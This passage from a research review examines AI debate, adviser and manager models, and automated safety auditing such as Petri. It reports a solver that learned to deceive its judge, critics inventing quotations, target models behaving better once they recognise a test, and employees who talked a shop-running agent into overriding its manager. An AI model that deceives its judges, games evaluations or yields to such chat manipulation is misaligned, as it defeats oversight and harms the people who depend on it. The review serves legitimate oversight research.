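That pilot was part of the most thorough test of inference-time debate with recent models, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A strong model solved programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. In the debates, a second copy of the strong model read the solution and could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

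They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for correct solutions and a score for incorrect ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{correct}} + F_1^{\text{incorrect}}}{2}$$

For each class, $TP$ counts the solutions that the judge rightly put in that class, $FP$ those it wrongly put there, and $FN$ those it should have put there but didn't. If 70 per cent of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because its F1 for the incorrect solutions is zero.

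| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked the solution itself, consultancy → debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

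A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the larger Qwen pair's gain from debate to 7.3 points, mostly because consultancy improved. In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, without the judge rejecting many more correct ones. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain on code, so the benefit came from criticism and not just from more text.

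Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the criticism instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. How often judges checked the criticism was measured only for correct verdicts, and for code only in a sample of transcripts. Still, a developer can measure both conditions on a few problems with known answers before relying on a debate.

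The forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case in which debate succeeded. The problem was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposed program declared the task impossible only when $s$ was smaller than $n$, although the smallest possible total is $2n - 1$. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When a critic gave the case $n = 3$, $s = 3$, where the smallest total is 5, the judge worked through it and rejected the program.

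Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. When the judge saw only the solution and that message, it reached the same verdict as after the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time in the three successful pairs. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. One criticism is therefore probably enough for a single verdict.

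### When fact-checking makes the verdict worse

An informal forum experiment from 2026 found that letting a judge look up a few facts made its verdicts worse. The experimenter had a model invent three fictional continents, then wrote 106 questions about them with its help. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, one assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of the continents, but after reading the debate it could ask another copy of Llama whether they supported a claim. That copy could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

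| Lookups allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest side won, Llama 3.3 70B judge (%) | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Dishonest side won, Llama 3 8B judge (%) | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 | not run |

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without lookups and wrongly with them. The larger judge usually went wrong because a lookup incorrectly returned "no" for something the honest debater had said. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The description recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the reply should have been "not addressed" instead of "no". The smaller judge more often looked up a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took the "yes" as a reason to believe that debater's conclusion.

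A more reliable lookup would fix the wrong replies but not the irrelevant questions, because the judge would still choose which claim to check. One confirmed fact shouldn't count for much, since a dishonest debater can mix true statements with a false conclusion. If it knew about the lookups, it could include harmless facts on purpose.

The larger judge was right 98 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the continents, so lookups could barely improve its accuracy. Either the wrong answers or the arguments for them must have been easy to spot, but the experiment had no run without a debate to show which. The figure for 20 lookups comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others. For the smaller judge, the rise at one lookup could be due to chance. The result is a good reason to test a lookup tool before giving it to a judge, but it doesn't show that fact-checking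 generally harms debate.

### How the failures look in a transcript

Michael and colleagues labelled the errors in each human debate that the judge got wrong, often with several labels per debate. There were only about 24 such debates, so the percentages are rough.

A falsehood is hard to spot when it matches what the judge already expects. In 29 per cent of these debates, the dishonest debater appealed to one of the judge's mistaken intuitions. The typical sign is a judge's comment that adopts a natural-sounding reading of the story that no quotation supports. Models can deceive much more crudely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic against a deliberately weakened judge. The critic learned to invent quotations and to claim that its opponent had misread the question, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. A program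 can catch an invented quotation by searching for it, but a genuine quotation with a misleading interpretation is harder to catch.

Poor evidence from the honest side was the most common error, at 46 per cent. The judge may weigh everything in the transcript sensibly and still choose wrongly, because the decisive passage is missing. The judge can't see this as readily as someone who has read the story. Useful signs are a claim that the other side never answers, or a quotation that a debater keeps using. Repeats made up 35 per cent of the quoted text in GPT-4's debates, compared with 3 per cent in the human ones. Khan and colleagues also found that weak arguments by the honest debater, usually with badly chosen quotations, were the main cause of wrong verdicts. Better debaters should make this error less often, but they will also be more convincing when they lie.

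In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching to the other answer. The sign is a verdict that relies on a claim to which the opponent had no chance to reply. The scoring gave judges a small reason to hurry. A judge who continued for $t$ extra rounds and gave the right answer a final probability $p$ received

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

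A judge whose probabilities are accurate can expect to gain about 0.05 by becoming 82 per cent sure instead of 80, so another round was usually worth the 0.05 penalty. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round after the opening statements and whenever the judge changes their mind. The extra round may not help model judges, which gained nothing from longer debates in the experiments where the debaters had only a prompt.

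A judge can look very thorough without understanding the arguments. In one of Elasky and colleagues' examples, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that failed when $n = 0$, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks that described a special case for $n = 0$ that wasn't in the code, and it confidently rejected the criticism. Counting the judge's checks would miss this error, so a monitor has to repeat at least one of them.

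### Can training or a better protocol repair debate?

Supporters of debate attribute many of these errors to current judges and debaters. Some remedies are simple. Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments and had model judges read every debate in both orders, because the models tended to favour longer arguments and arguments in particular positions. They also found that human judges of static debates were right in 94 per cent of the verdicts they gave with at least 75 per cent confidence. Those verdicts covered 65 per cent of the questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that model judges are at a disadvantage because they are trained mostly to answer questions directly, and suggest training them to judge debates. For arguments too complex to judge, Elasky and colleagues cite prover–estimator debate, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) that aims to remove the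 advantage of confusing the judge, though its support is so far theoretical.

The main evidence for repair by training comes from a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary arrangement, the judge reads a solution, and its approval is the solver's reward. In the debate arrangement, the same model that writes the solution also plays a critic. The judge votes eight times, and the solver's reward is its share of the votes, $r$, while the critic's is $1 - r$. The training never uses the correct answers.

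Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near there. The peak without a critic was 72.6 per cent, and training on the correct answers reached 77.3, so debate closed a little under half of the gap:

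$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The gain at the peak is small. The stability matters more, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

Training also changes whether extra rounds help. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the judge stayed more accurate with a rebuttal from the solver than with a single criticism. With the rebuttal, the solver's final accuracy was nearly as high as with the stronger judge. This doesn't contradict Elasky and colleagues, who measured single verdicts and left open whether rebuttals help in training.

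However, the critic didn't learn to be honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but because it got no reward for doing so, it quibbled as much as a critic told to attack. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will deceive the judge by default unless restrained. Their limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. When they instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, although a critic trained only to classify solutions became accurate. This suggests that the judge is harder to fix than the critic.

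A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to easier problems and a limit on how long the model could reason, which is plausible but untested. Their own experiment used problems with definite answers and a judge closely related to the debaters. On a research plan or a question of values, the critic may have no decisive error to point to, and they expect a judge to find it much harder to tell a valid objection from a merely persuasive one.

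## One model prompting or supervising another's work

Many models direct others in tasks such as fixing code, working out a tax bill or running a shop. An adviser writes hints, a manager sets goals and approves requests, and a critic or monitor checks the output. Each can improve the work only by contributing something that the model doing the task (the executor) lacks, such as information, skill or the authority to stop a bad decision.

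### Training a small adviser on a larger model's results

Customers of a commercial model usually can't change its weights, but they can change what it reads. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, trained a small model to write a hint for each input. In one experiment, the hint was a list of keywords for ChatGPT to include in a news summary. The small model first learned to predict which keywords from an article appeared in a reference summary. It then practised on ChatGPT itself. For each article $x$ it wrote keywords $z$, ChatGPT wrote a summary $y$, and the small model received the reward

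$$r = R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{p(z \mid x)}$$

where $R$ measures how closely the summary's wording matches the reference. The second term penalises hints that have become much more likely under the current model $\pi$ than under the model $p$ from the first stage, which keeps the training from straying too far. With 4,000 training articles, ChatGPT's overlap scores rose by 4 to 13 per cent. The hints mostly supplied information about what the reference writers tended to include, so the summaries became more similar to the references but not necessarily better.

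Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, removed the need for example hints. Their adviser, a small open model, tries several pieces of advice on the same task. The executor acts on each, and GRPO, the method that also trained Meta-Moderator, reinforces the advice that led to the best results. For code repairs, the reward after $n$ steps was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the repair failed} \\ 0.5 + 0.5 \times \dfrac{40 - n}{40} & \text{if it succeeded} \end{cases}$$

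A successful repair earns 0.75 if it takes 20 steps and 0.875 if it takes 10, so an adviser gains little by hurrying the executor and risking a failed repair.

| Task and executor | No adviser | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini (% right) | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| Translation from Kalamang, GPT-4o mini (score) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Code repairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash (% fixed) | 61.2 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
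| The same repairs (average steps) | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

Advice from untrained advisers worsened results on two of the three tasks. The trained advisers also helped stronger executors than the ones they had trained with. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the tax problems rose from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro needed 26.3 steps per repair instead of 31.7, a reduction of 17 per cent. The abstract gives Gemini 3 Pro's reduction as 24.6 per cent, but that figure matches the result for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests covered only 25 tax problems and 49 repairs to a single software library.

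The gains were largest where the executor lacked information. On Kalamang, a language with very little written material, advice helped GPT-4o mini much more than GPT-5, whose score rose from 46.2 to 47.8. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the adviser brought no significant gain. In another test, the executor wrote reviews for people whose preferred length could be learned only from the reward. For a reader who wanted ten words, the adviser recommended 500 to 600 before training and eight to ten afterwards.

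When the executor can be trained, training it directly works better than using an adviser. On the Kalamang task with an open executor, a trained adviser raised the score from 31.2 to 39.0, while training the executor directly raised it to 42.4.

### Learning from the executor's mistakes

A single reward at the end of a task doesn't show which piece of advice was at fault. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, starts from the graded failures of the executor (the model being advised). A strong model describes each failure, and the descriptions are the basis for a fixed list of strategies and specific fixes. The program then runs the executor under every strategy on every training question and records which scored best. A teacher model that can see the grades writes the advice that would have helped, and an 8-billion-parameter adviser learns to write it from the question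 alone.

For example, someone may ask for a table of a company's revenue by product when the company publishes only percentages. An executor that hasn't learned to handle this may fill the table with its own estimates. The adviser can learn the general rule (report the percentages and state that the dollar figures aren't available), but it can't learn to supply an answer that only the teacher had.

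On 220 financial research questions, advice raised the score of a commercial agent from 52.9 to 56.6 per cent. The advised version was also 37 per cent cheaper per question than the agent's own high-effort setting, which scored 56.0. Koyluoglu works for Samaya, the company that makes the agent, so an independent test would be useful. In a simulated shop, a much smaller executor completed 23.2 per cent of purchases correctly with advice and 3.8 per cent without. Much of the advice repeated the size or colour requested in the customer's instruction as a button to click. The executor already had this information but tended to miss it.

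Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AdviSD*, looked for the moments when advice makes a difference. Suppose an executor searches for flights competently but guesses the passenger's identification number when it books. Better advice about the search is wasted, and training on it can even make the adviser worse elsewhere. After a flawed attempt, a separate model proposes corrections to the advice. The program then takes the executor's recorded reply $y$, which has $T$ tokens, and calculates how much the advice changed the adviser's own prediction of that reply:

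$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(y_t \mid \text{with advice}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid \text{without advice})\right]$$

In each sum, the prediction also uses the tokens before $y_t$. If $c$ is close to zero, the advice probably didn't affect the reply, and the program skips that correction. It sets the cut-off for $c$ by measuring the effect of irrelevant advice from other tasks. If the adviser should have given advice but didn't, the program keeps the correction regardless of $c$.

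The table shows accuracy on BFCL-v3, a test of using software tools over several turns.

| Adviser | Gemini 3.7 Flash as executor (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as executor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| The executor's own model | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on rewards only | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on rewards and random corrections | 62.9 | 60.6 |
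| Qwen3-8B trained on rewards and selected corrections | 67.8 | 63.1 |

The selected corrections did better than an equal number of random ones, so the selection seems to help. Advice from the executor's own model helped on this test, but on a telecoms customer-service test it lowered Gemini's score by 7.9 points and Claude's by 5.0. A second copy of the same model adds no knowledge or skill, though it may catch an oversight. The trained adviser, which had no training on the telecoms test, scored slightly higher on it than either model alone.

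### Asking a stronger model for help

An adviser can also be the more capable model. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a tool that lets a cheaper Claude model consult Opus, which reads the work so far and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Haiku scored 41.2 per cent with Opus as its adviser and 19.7 per cent alone. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet scored 2.7 points higher on a coding test with advice and cost 11.9 per cent less. That comparison isolates the effect of advice less well, because the unadvised Sonnet used extended thinking, while the advised one did not and had a different system prompt. Elsewhere, Anthropic says the tool is less suited to single questions, which leave nothing to plan.

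In this design the executor decides when to ask, and executors often don't. When Asawa and colleagues gave strong models the option of requesting advice, they rarely used it. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, took the decision away from the executor. Their controller can call the adviser before each new instruction, when progress stalls, or just before the executor delivers its work. It learns from the return

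$$G = Y - \kappa N$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of consultations, and $\kappa$ is the price of each. The controller distinguishes only 24 situations, based on the stage of the work, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether it has already asked for advice.

Gemini 3 Flash was the executor and Gemini 3.1 Pro the adviser. The results below are for 50 software repairs, averaged over three runs.

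| Who asks for advice, and when | Solved (%) | Cost of the test ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Flash alone) | 18.0 | 11.48 |
| The system's own coordinating model | 29.3 | 15.77 |
| Random moments | 28.0 | 17.33 |
| Every opportunity, up to 4 times | 34.0 | 21.39 |
| Fixed rules | 41.3 | 21.50 |
| The trained controller, up to 4 times | 48.0 | 22.09 |
| Every opportunity, up to 10 times | 54.7 | 27.81 |
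| Nobody (Pro does the whole task) | 62.0 | 45.90 |

The coordinating model asked for advice only 0.4 times per task, mostly towards the end, compared with 2.8 times for the trained controller. Timing also mattered, because asking at random moments used nearly as many consultations as the controller but solved far fewer tasks. Asking at every opportunity did poorly partly because of the limit of four consultations, which long tasks could use up before the final check. With a limit of ten, asking at every opportunity solved more repair tasks than the trained controller, at a higher cost. On a customer-service test, raising the limit to ten lowered the success rate.

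The executor, Flash, didn't always act on advice from Pro, which was more skilled but had no authority over it. A model that labelled the controller's remaining failures attributed 58 per cent of them mainly to ignored advice, and people who checked a sample confirmed that relevant advice had reached the executor. This doesn't prove that following the advice would have solved the tasks. The problem was worst just before delivery, when the executor ignored 36 to 40 per cent of the advice.

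### A manager with authority but no extra skill

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money in the first phase, partly by giving discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager, another agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set goals such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a chat channel. Cash also announced that it had to approve every financial decision and that margins had to be at least 50 per cent.

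Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. That is an approval rate of roughly 89 per cent:

$$\frac{8}{8+1} \approx 0.89$$

The rate alone doesn't show that Cash was too lenient, because Claudius may have stopped making its worst requests once it had to ask. The better evidence is that refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash had reduced discounts but allowed more of these costlier concessions. If an item costs the shop 6 dollars and sells for 10, a 20 per cent discount still leaves a profit of 2 dollars, but a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves a loss of 6.

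Cash and Claudius also drifted together. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had been chatting all night, as in the "spiritual bliss" conversations described earlier. In one exchange, Cash celebrated "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" after nearly 13 hours, and Claudius replied with more praise and a list of achievements. Cash, the manager, contributed to the drift that a moderator would be expected to stop. Anthropic eventually fixed this with firmer prompts.

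The shop did improve, and losing weeks became rare. But Anthropic had also switched to newer models, given Claudius a customer database, and made the purchase price of each item visible. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It concludes that Cash wasn't much help and may have been a hindrance. There was no parallel shop without a manager, so this is a judgement from experience, but the refunds support it.

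Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead, even though Cash had the authority to refuse. A staff member had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Adding an agent to design and order merchandise worked better, which Anthropic attributes partly to that agent's clearly separate job.

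Even Cash's authority was fragile. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. The employee then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius seemed to confuse naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control and give Cash the job, as already planned. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later tested the system in their newsroom. According to a reporter's account in To Vima, they staged a successful "boardroom coup" against Cash, and Claudius gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. If a manager's approval exists only as an instruction in a chat, a convincing message can override it. A payment program that rejects any sale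 without a valid approval would be harder to bypass with a message, though it wouldn't improve the manager's decisions.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. Running the same shop with and without a manager would test management better than opening more shops.

### Reviewing work before delivery

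A critic reads a finished attempt, so it has something specific to check. For the tax problems, Asawa and colleagues had the executor make a first attempt, the adviser comment on it, and the executor revise its answer. Their results therefore also measure what a critic can do.

Like debate, review can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. With the untrained critic, accuracy fell from 0.648 to 0.520. If the first attempts were as accurate as the executor working alone, the share $c$ of right answers that the critic spoiled must have been

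$$c \geq \frac{0.648 - 0.520}{0.648} \approx 0.20$$

or at least a fifth, even if it never corrected a wrong one. With the trained critic, accuracy rose to 0.768, so at least 34 per cent of the wrong answers became right. The test had few problems, so these bounds are rough.

By the same arithmetic as for debate, if an executor is right 95 per cent of the time, a critic improves its accuracy only by correcting wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. A monitor that only flags errors doesn't change the answer directly, but somebody has to read its flags, and most of DRIFTJudge's flags in debates were false alarms.

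Sowietzki and colleagues' system shows how useful review by a more skilled reviewer can be. When Flash repaired software alone, 86 per cent of its failures came mainly from not verifying its work. With the trained controller, which made more than half of its consultations just before delivery, that share fell to 34 per cent. The number of such failures also fell, to 26 over three runs, compared with 70 when consultations came at random moments. Many of the remaining failures involved ignored advice.

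A developer could respond by letting the reviewer block delivery until the executor has dealt with each objection. Whether that helps depends on how often the reviewer raises false alarms. In the debate experiments, some critics quibbled with correct work unless their training rewarded them for confirming it, and a reviewer like that would hold up good work along with bad. A safer rule would let the reviewer block delivery only for objections that a program can confirm, such as a failed test or a supplier's price that doesn't match the quote.

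### Auditors that lead a test conversation

A developer may also want to test a model's behaviour before deploying it. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates part of this testing. According to Anthropic, one model holds long conversations with the model being tested (the target), using simulated users and tools, and the system then scores and summarises the target's behaviour. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that the first tests covered 14 models and found problems such as deception. Anthropic also used these methods in its reports on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri.

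The testing model, called the auditor, has more control than a debate moderator. It can write both the user's messages and the results that the target's tools seem to return. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops the tool, states in its documentation, *Inspect Petri*, that by default the auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different message. A third model acts as the judge. The auditor doesn't need to be more capable than the target, because its main advantage is information that the target isn't supposed to have, namely that the situation is a test.

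The audit becomes less reliable if the target notices. Let $q$ be the share of tests that the target recognises, $b_0$ the rate of bad behaviour when it doesn't recognise the test, and $b_1$ the rate when it does. The audit measures

$$b_{\text{measured}} = (1-q)\,b_0 + q\,b_1$$

If a target model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, but recognises 60 per cent of an audit's tests and behaves perfectly in those, the audit will find misbehaviour in only 4 per cent of its tests. An audit can also overstate misbehaviour if the target treats an obviously artificial scenario as fiction and plays along. Discarding conversations in which the target mentions a test would only partly help, since the target may recognise a test without saying so.

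Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make the tests harder to recognise. Meridian Labs' version includes a filter for unrealistic messages from the auditor, but a developer has to turn it on. Another addition, Dish, runs the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in real use. Anthropic presents this as far more realistic, and it leaves the auditor less to invent. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results, so a clumsy request or an implausible file can reveal to the target that it is being tested.

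Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme measured the effect of giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. They were testing for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. The average "realism win rate", which compares how realistic tests look, rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. Perhaps the targets' behaviour depended little on whether the test looked real, or perhaps they still recognised too many of the improved tests for a difference to appear. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the same model's behaviour in audits and in real use.

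## Testing whether the moderator made a difference

Many experiments on moderators, including Reza's, had no run without one, so they can't show what the moderator contributed. A developer who wants to know whether a moderator helps can proceed like this:

1. Choose one main measure that fits the aim, such as the share of right answers, and write down what change would count as success.
2. Pick questions that nobody used to write or train the moderator.
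3. Run every question under every condition, with the same debaters, sides and number of debater turns. Repeat each run several times, because a model's answers vary.
4. Remove the moderator's messages before grading, so that the grader can't easily tell the conditions apart. (Replies such as "to answer your question" will still give some away.)
5. Compare the conditions question by question, then read transcripts to see how any difference arose.

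### Four comparisons

| Compare the moderator with | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| No moderator | The debaters would have changed anyway |
| A silent moderator, which the debaters' instructions mention but which never posts | Expecting a moderator was enough |
| A fixed list of questions, posted at set times | Any sensible question would have worked |
| A single model with the same amount of computation | The extra text and extra attempts produced the gain |

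The run without a moderator is the least a test needs, since most pairs of models drift towards agreement by themselves.

Few experiments separate the effect of a moderator's messages from the effect of its label. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) comes close. A bot called Alex added new arguments to people's discussions of AI in healthcare. Depending on the group, it was labelled a moderator, an AI moderator or an AI participant, or was given no role. According to the paper's full title, the bot broadened the discussion even when people knew it was an AI. Other groups had no bot, but no group had a bot that stayed silent. Only messages labelled as a moderator's appeared in orange, so comparing moderator with participant mixes the effects of role and colour.

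Comparing the moderator with a fixed list of messages tests whether it needs to read the conversation. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. Members of 281 five-person groups received different facts about three invented cities, and each group chose one city to host a sporting event. Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups with no help. A single opening message about sharing information added 1.3, nearly half as much, though that increase could be due to chance. Neither improved the decision. The best city won in 23 per cent of the GPT-4o groups and 31 per cent of the groups with no help, a difference well within chance.

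*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect on a similar task. With GPT-5 as facilitator, 56.5 per cent of three-person groups chose the best of three job candidates, compared with 32.6 per cent without it. GPT-5 didn't know the candidates' ratings. It summarised, prompted quiet members or argued for an alternative whenever it judged that this would help. But the study had no comparison group that received the same kinds of message at set times, so GPT-5's judgement may not have contributed to the effect.

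The measure is also a problem, because it counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were more than four times as high with GPT-5, so part of the gain may come from more agreement rather than better judgement. Counting majority votes, as Alsobay and colleagues did, would separate the two effects.

The single model needs as many tokens as the debaters and moderator read and wrote in total. It can use them for a vote or for isolated self-correction, both described earlier. If the aim is a range of views, it can write both sides itself.

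### Faults in the measures

Reza measured agreement by the cosine similarity of embeddings, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Take two opposed sentences:

- The town should close the high street to cars.
- The town should not close the high street to cars.

The simplest embedding just counts words. The first sentence has "the" twice and seven other words once, so its squared counts add up to 11. The second adds "not", which makes 12. The similarity is

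$$\frac{11}{\sqrt{11}\,\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.96$$

"Pedestrians deserve a centre without traffic" supports the first sentence but shares no words with it, so it scores 0. Modern embeddings capture meaning much better than counting shared words does, but they still tend to place texts on the same subject close together, so a high score may only mean that both debaters are still discussing the high street.

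Reza's results show that the similarity scale is hard to interpret. A debate about film critics, which Reza presents as polarisation, ended with a similarity of 0.77. For each topic, a developer should first score some statements that plainly disagree with each other, and treat that score as the floor instead of zero.

A model can also infer each speaker's position, as in Liu and colleagues' *PROMEDIATE*. People who checked 200 of the inferred positions accepted 83.5 per cent and rejected 11 per cent. An error can last for many turns, because the program keeps a position until that speaker mentions the topic again. When people judged which of two excerpts showed more agreement, their choice matched the program's 91 per cent of the time. That is good enough to detect large differences, but many of the reported differences between moderators were only a few points.

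A model's report of its own confidence is text it generates, not an observation of its inner state. In Reza's seven-round debates, the "analyst" and the "ethicist" both reported an average confidence of 0.856. Figures this steady may mean that confidence didn't vary, or that the model gives much the same number whatever happens. Researchers could check by asking for its confidence again after a debate it has clearly lost, or by seeing whether it keeps its answer when given a new objection.

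Participants' reports can also mislead. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss how to divide money between charities, with and without a facilitator. Many participants praised the facilitators for including everyone. Yet how often members spoke varied about as much with a facilitator (variances of 2.39 and 2.14 for the two kinds tested) as without one (2.22).

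Model graders may favour their own work. In *PROMEDIATE*, GPT-4.1 rated the interventions of three moderators, including itself, on a five-point scale. It gave 4.84 to its own, 3.87 to o4-mini's and 3.79 to Claude Sonnet 4's, although agreement rose slightly more when o4-mini moderated. GPT-4.1's interventions may have been better, but a grader from another developer would make the result easier to trust.

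Model graders also struggle to detect small differences between moderators. In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people to play the users who had written controversial Reddit comments while a model tried to moderate them. GPT-4's ratings of the moderators correlated with people's ratings at 0.37 to 0.60. GPT-4 rated the weaker moderators too generously and was unreliable when two moderators were close in quality.

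Even a model judge that matches people's judgements may not predict results. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu and colleagues adjusted their judge until it agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.70). The judge preferred the learned facilitator's decisions 61.4 per cent of the time, but live groups with that facilitator reached no more agreements than before.

The risk is greatest when there is no answer key. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (Bailey, 2025) ranked models by having judges compare their answers to problems with no agreed solution. For such problems, a developer should at least use several graders and have people check a sample.

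### Whether a gain could be luck

Hu and colleagues' trained moderator scored 67.2 per cent on 500 MMLU questions, and the prompted one scored 61.6. If the two runs were independent, the gain in standard errors would be

$$\frac{0.672 - 0.616}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.672 \times 0.328 + 0.616 \times 0.384}{500}}} = \frac{0.056}{0.0302} \approx 1.85$$

The usual threshold is 1.96, so the gain narrowly misses it. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.3 to 11.5 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of this size, each moderator would need

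$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.2204 + 0.2365)}{0.056^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

questions. With 500, the chance is a little under half.

But the runs weren't independent, because both moderators faced the same questions and a hard question tends to defeat both. The right test is a paired one, which looks only at the questions where the results differ. Let $b$ be the number that only the trained moderator got right, and $c$ the number that only the prompted one got right. McNemar's test uses

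$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

The published scores fix $b - c$ at 28, but they don't reveal $b + c$.

| Only the trained moderator right ($b$) | Only the prompted one right ($c$) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36 | 2.80 |
| 114 | 86 | 1.98 |
| 129 | 101 | 1.85 |
| 164 | 136 | 1.62 |

If the two sets of right answers were unrelated, the moderators would differ on about 230 questions, which gives the same 1.85 as before. They probably differed on fewer, and the gain passes the threshold if they differed on 204 or fewer. Checking this requires a file with one row per question, showing whether each moderator got it right. If each question was run several times, the developer should first average its runs, because repeated attempts at the same question don't count as separate questions. Even a clear result wouldn't show that training a second moderator from scratch would repeat the gain.

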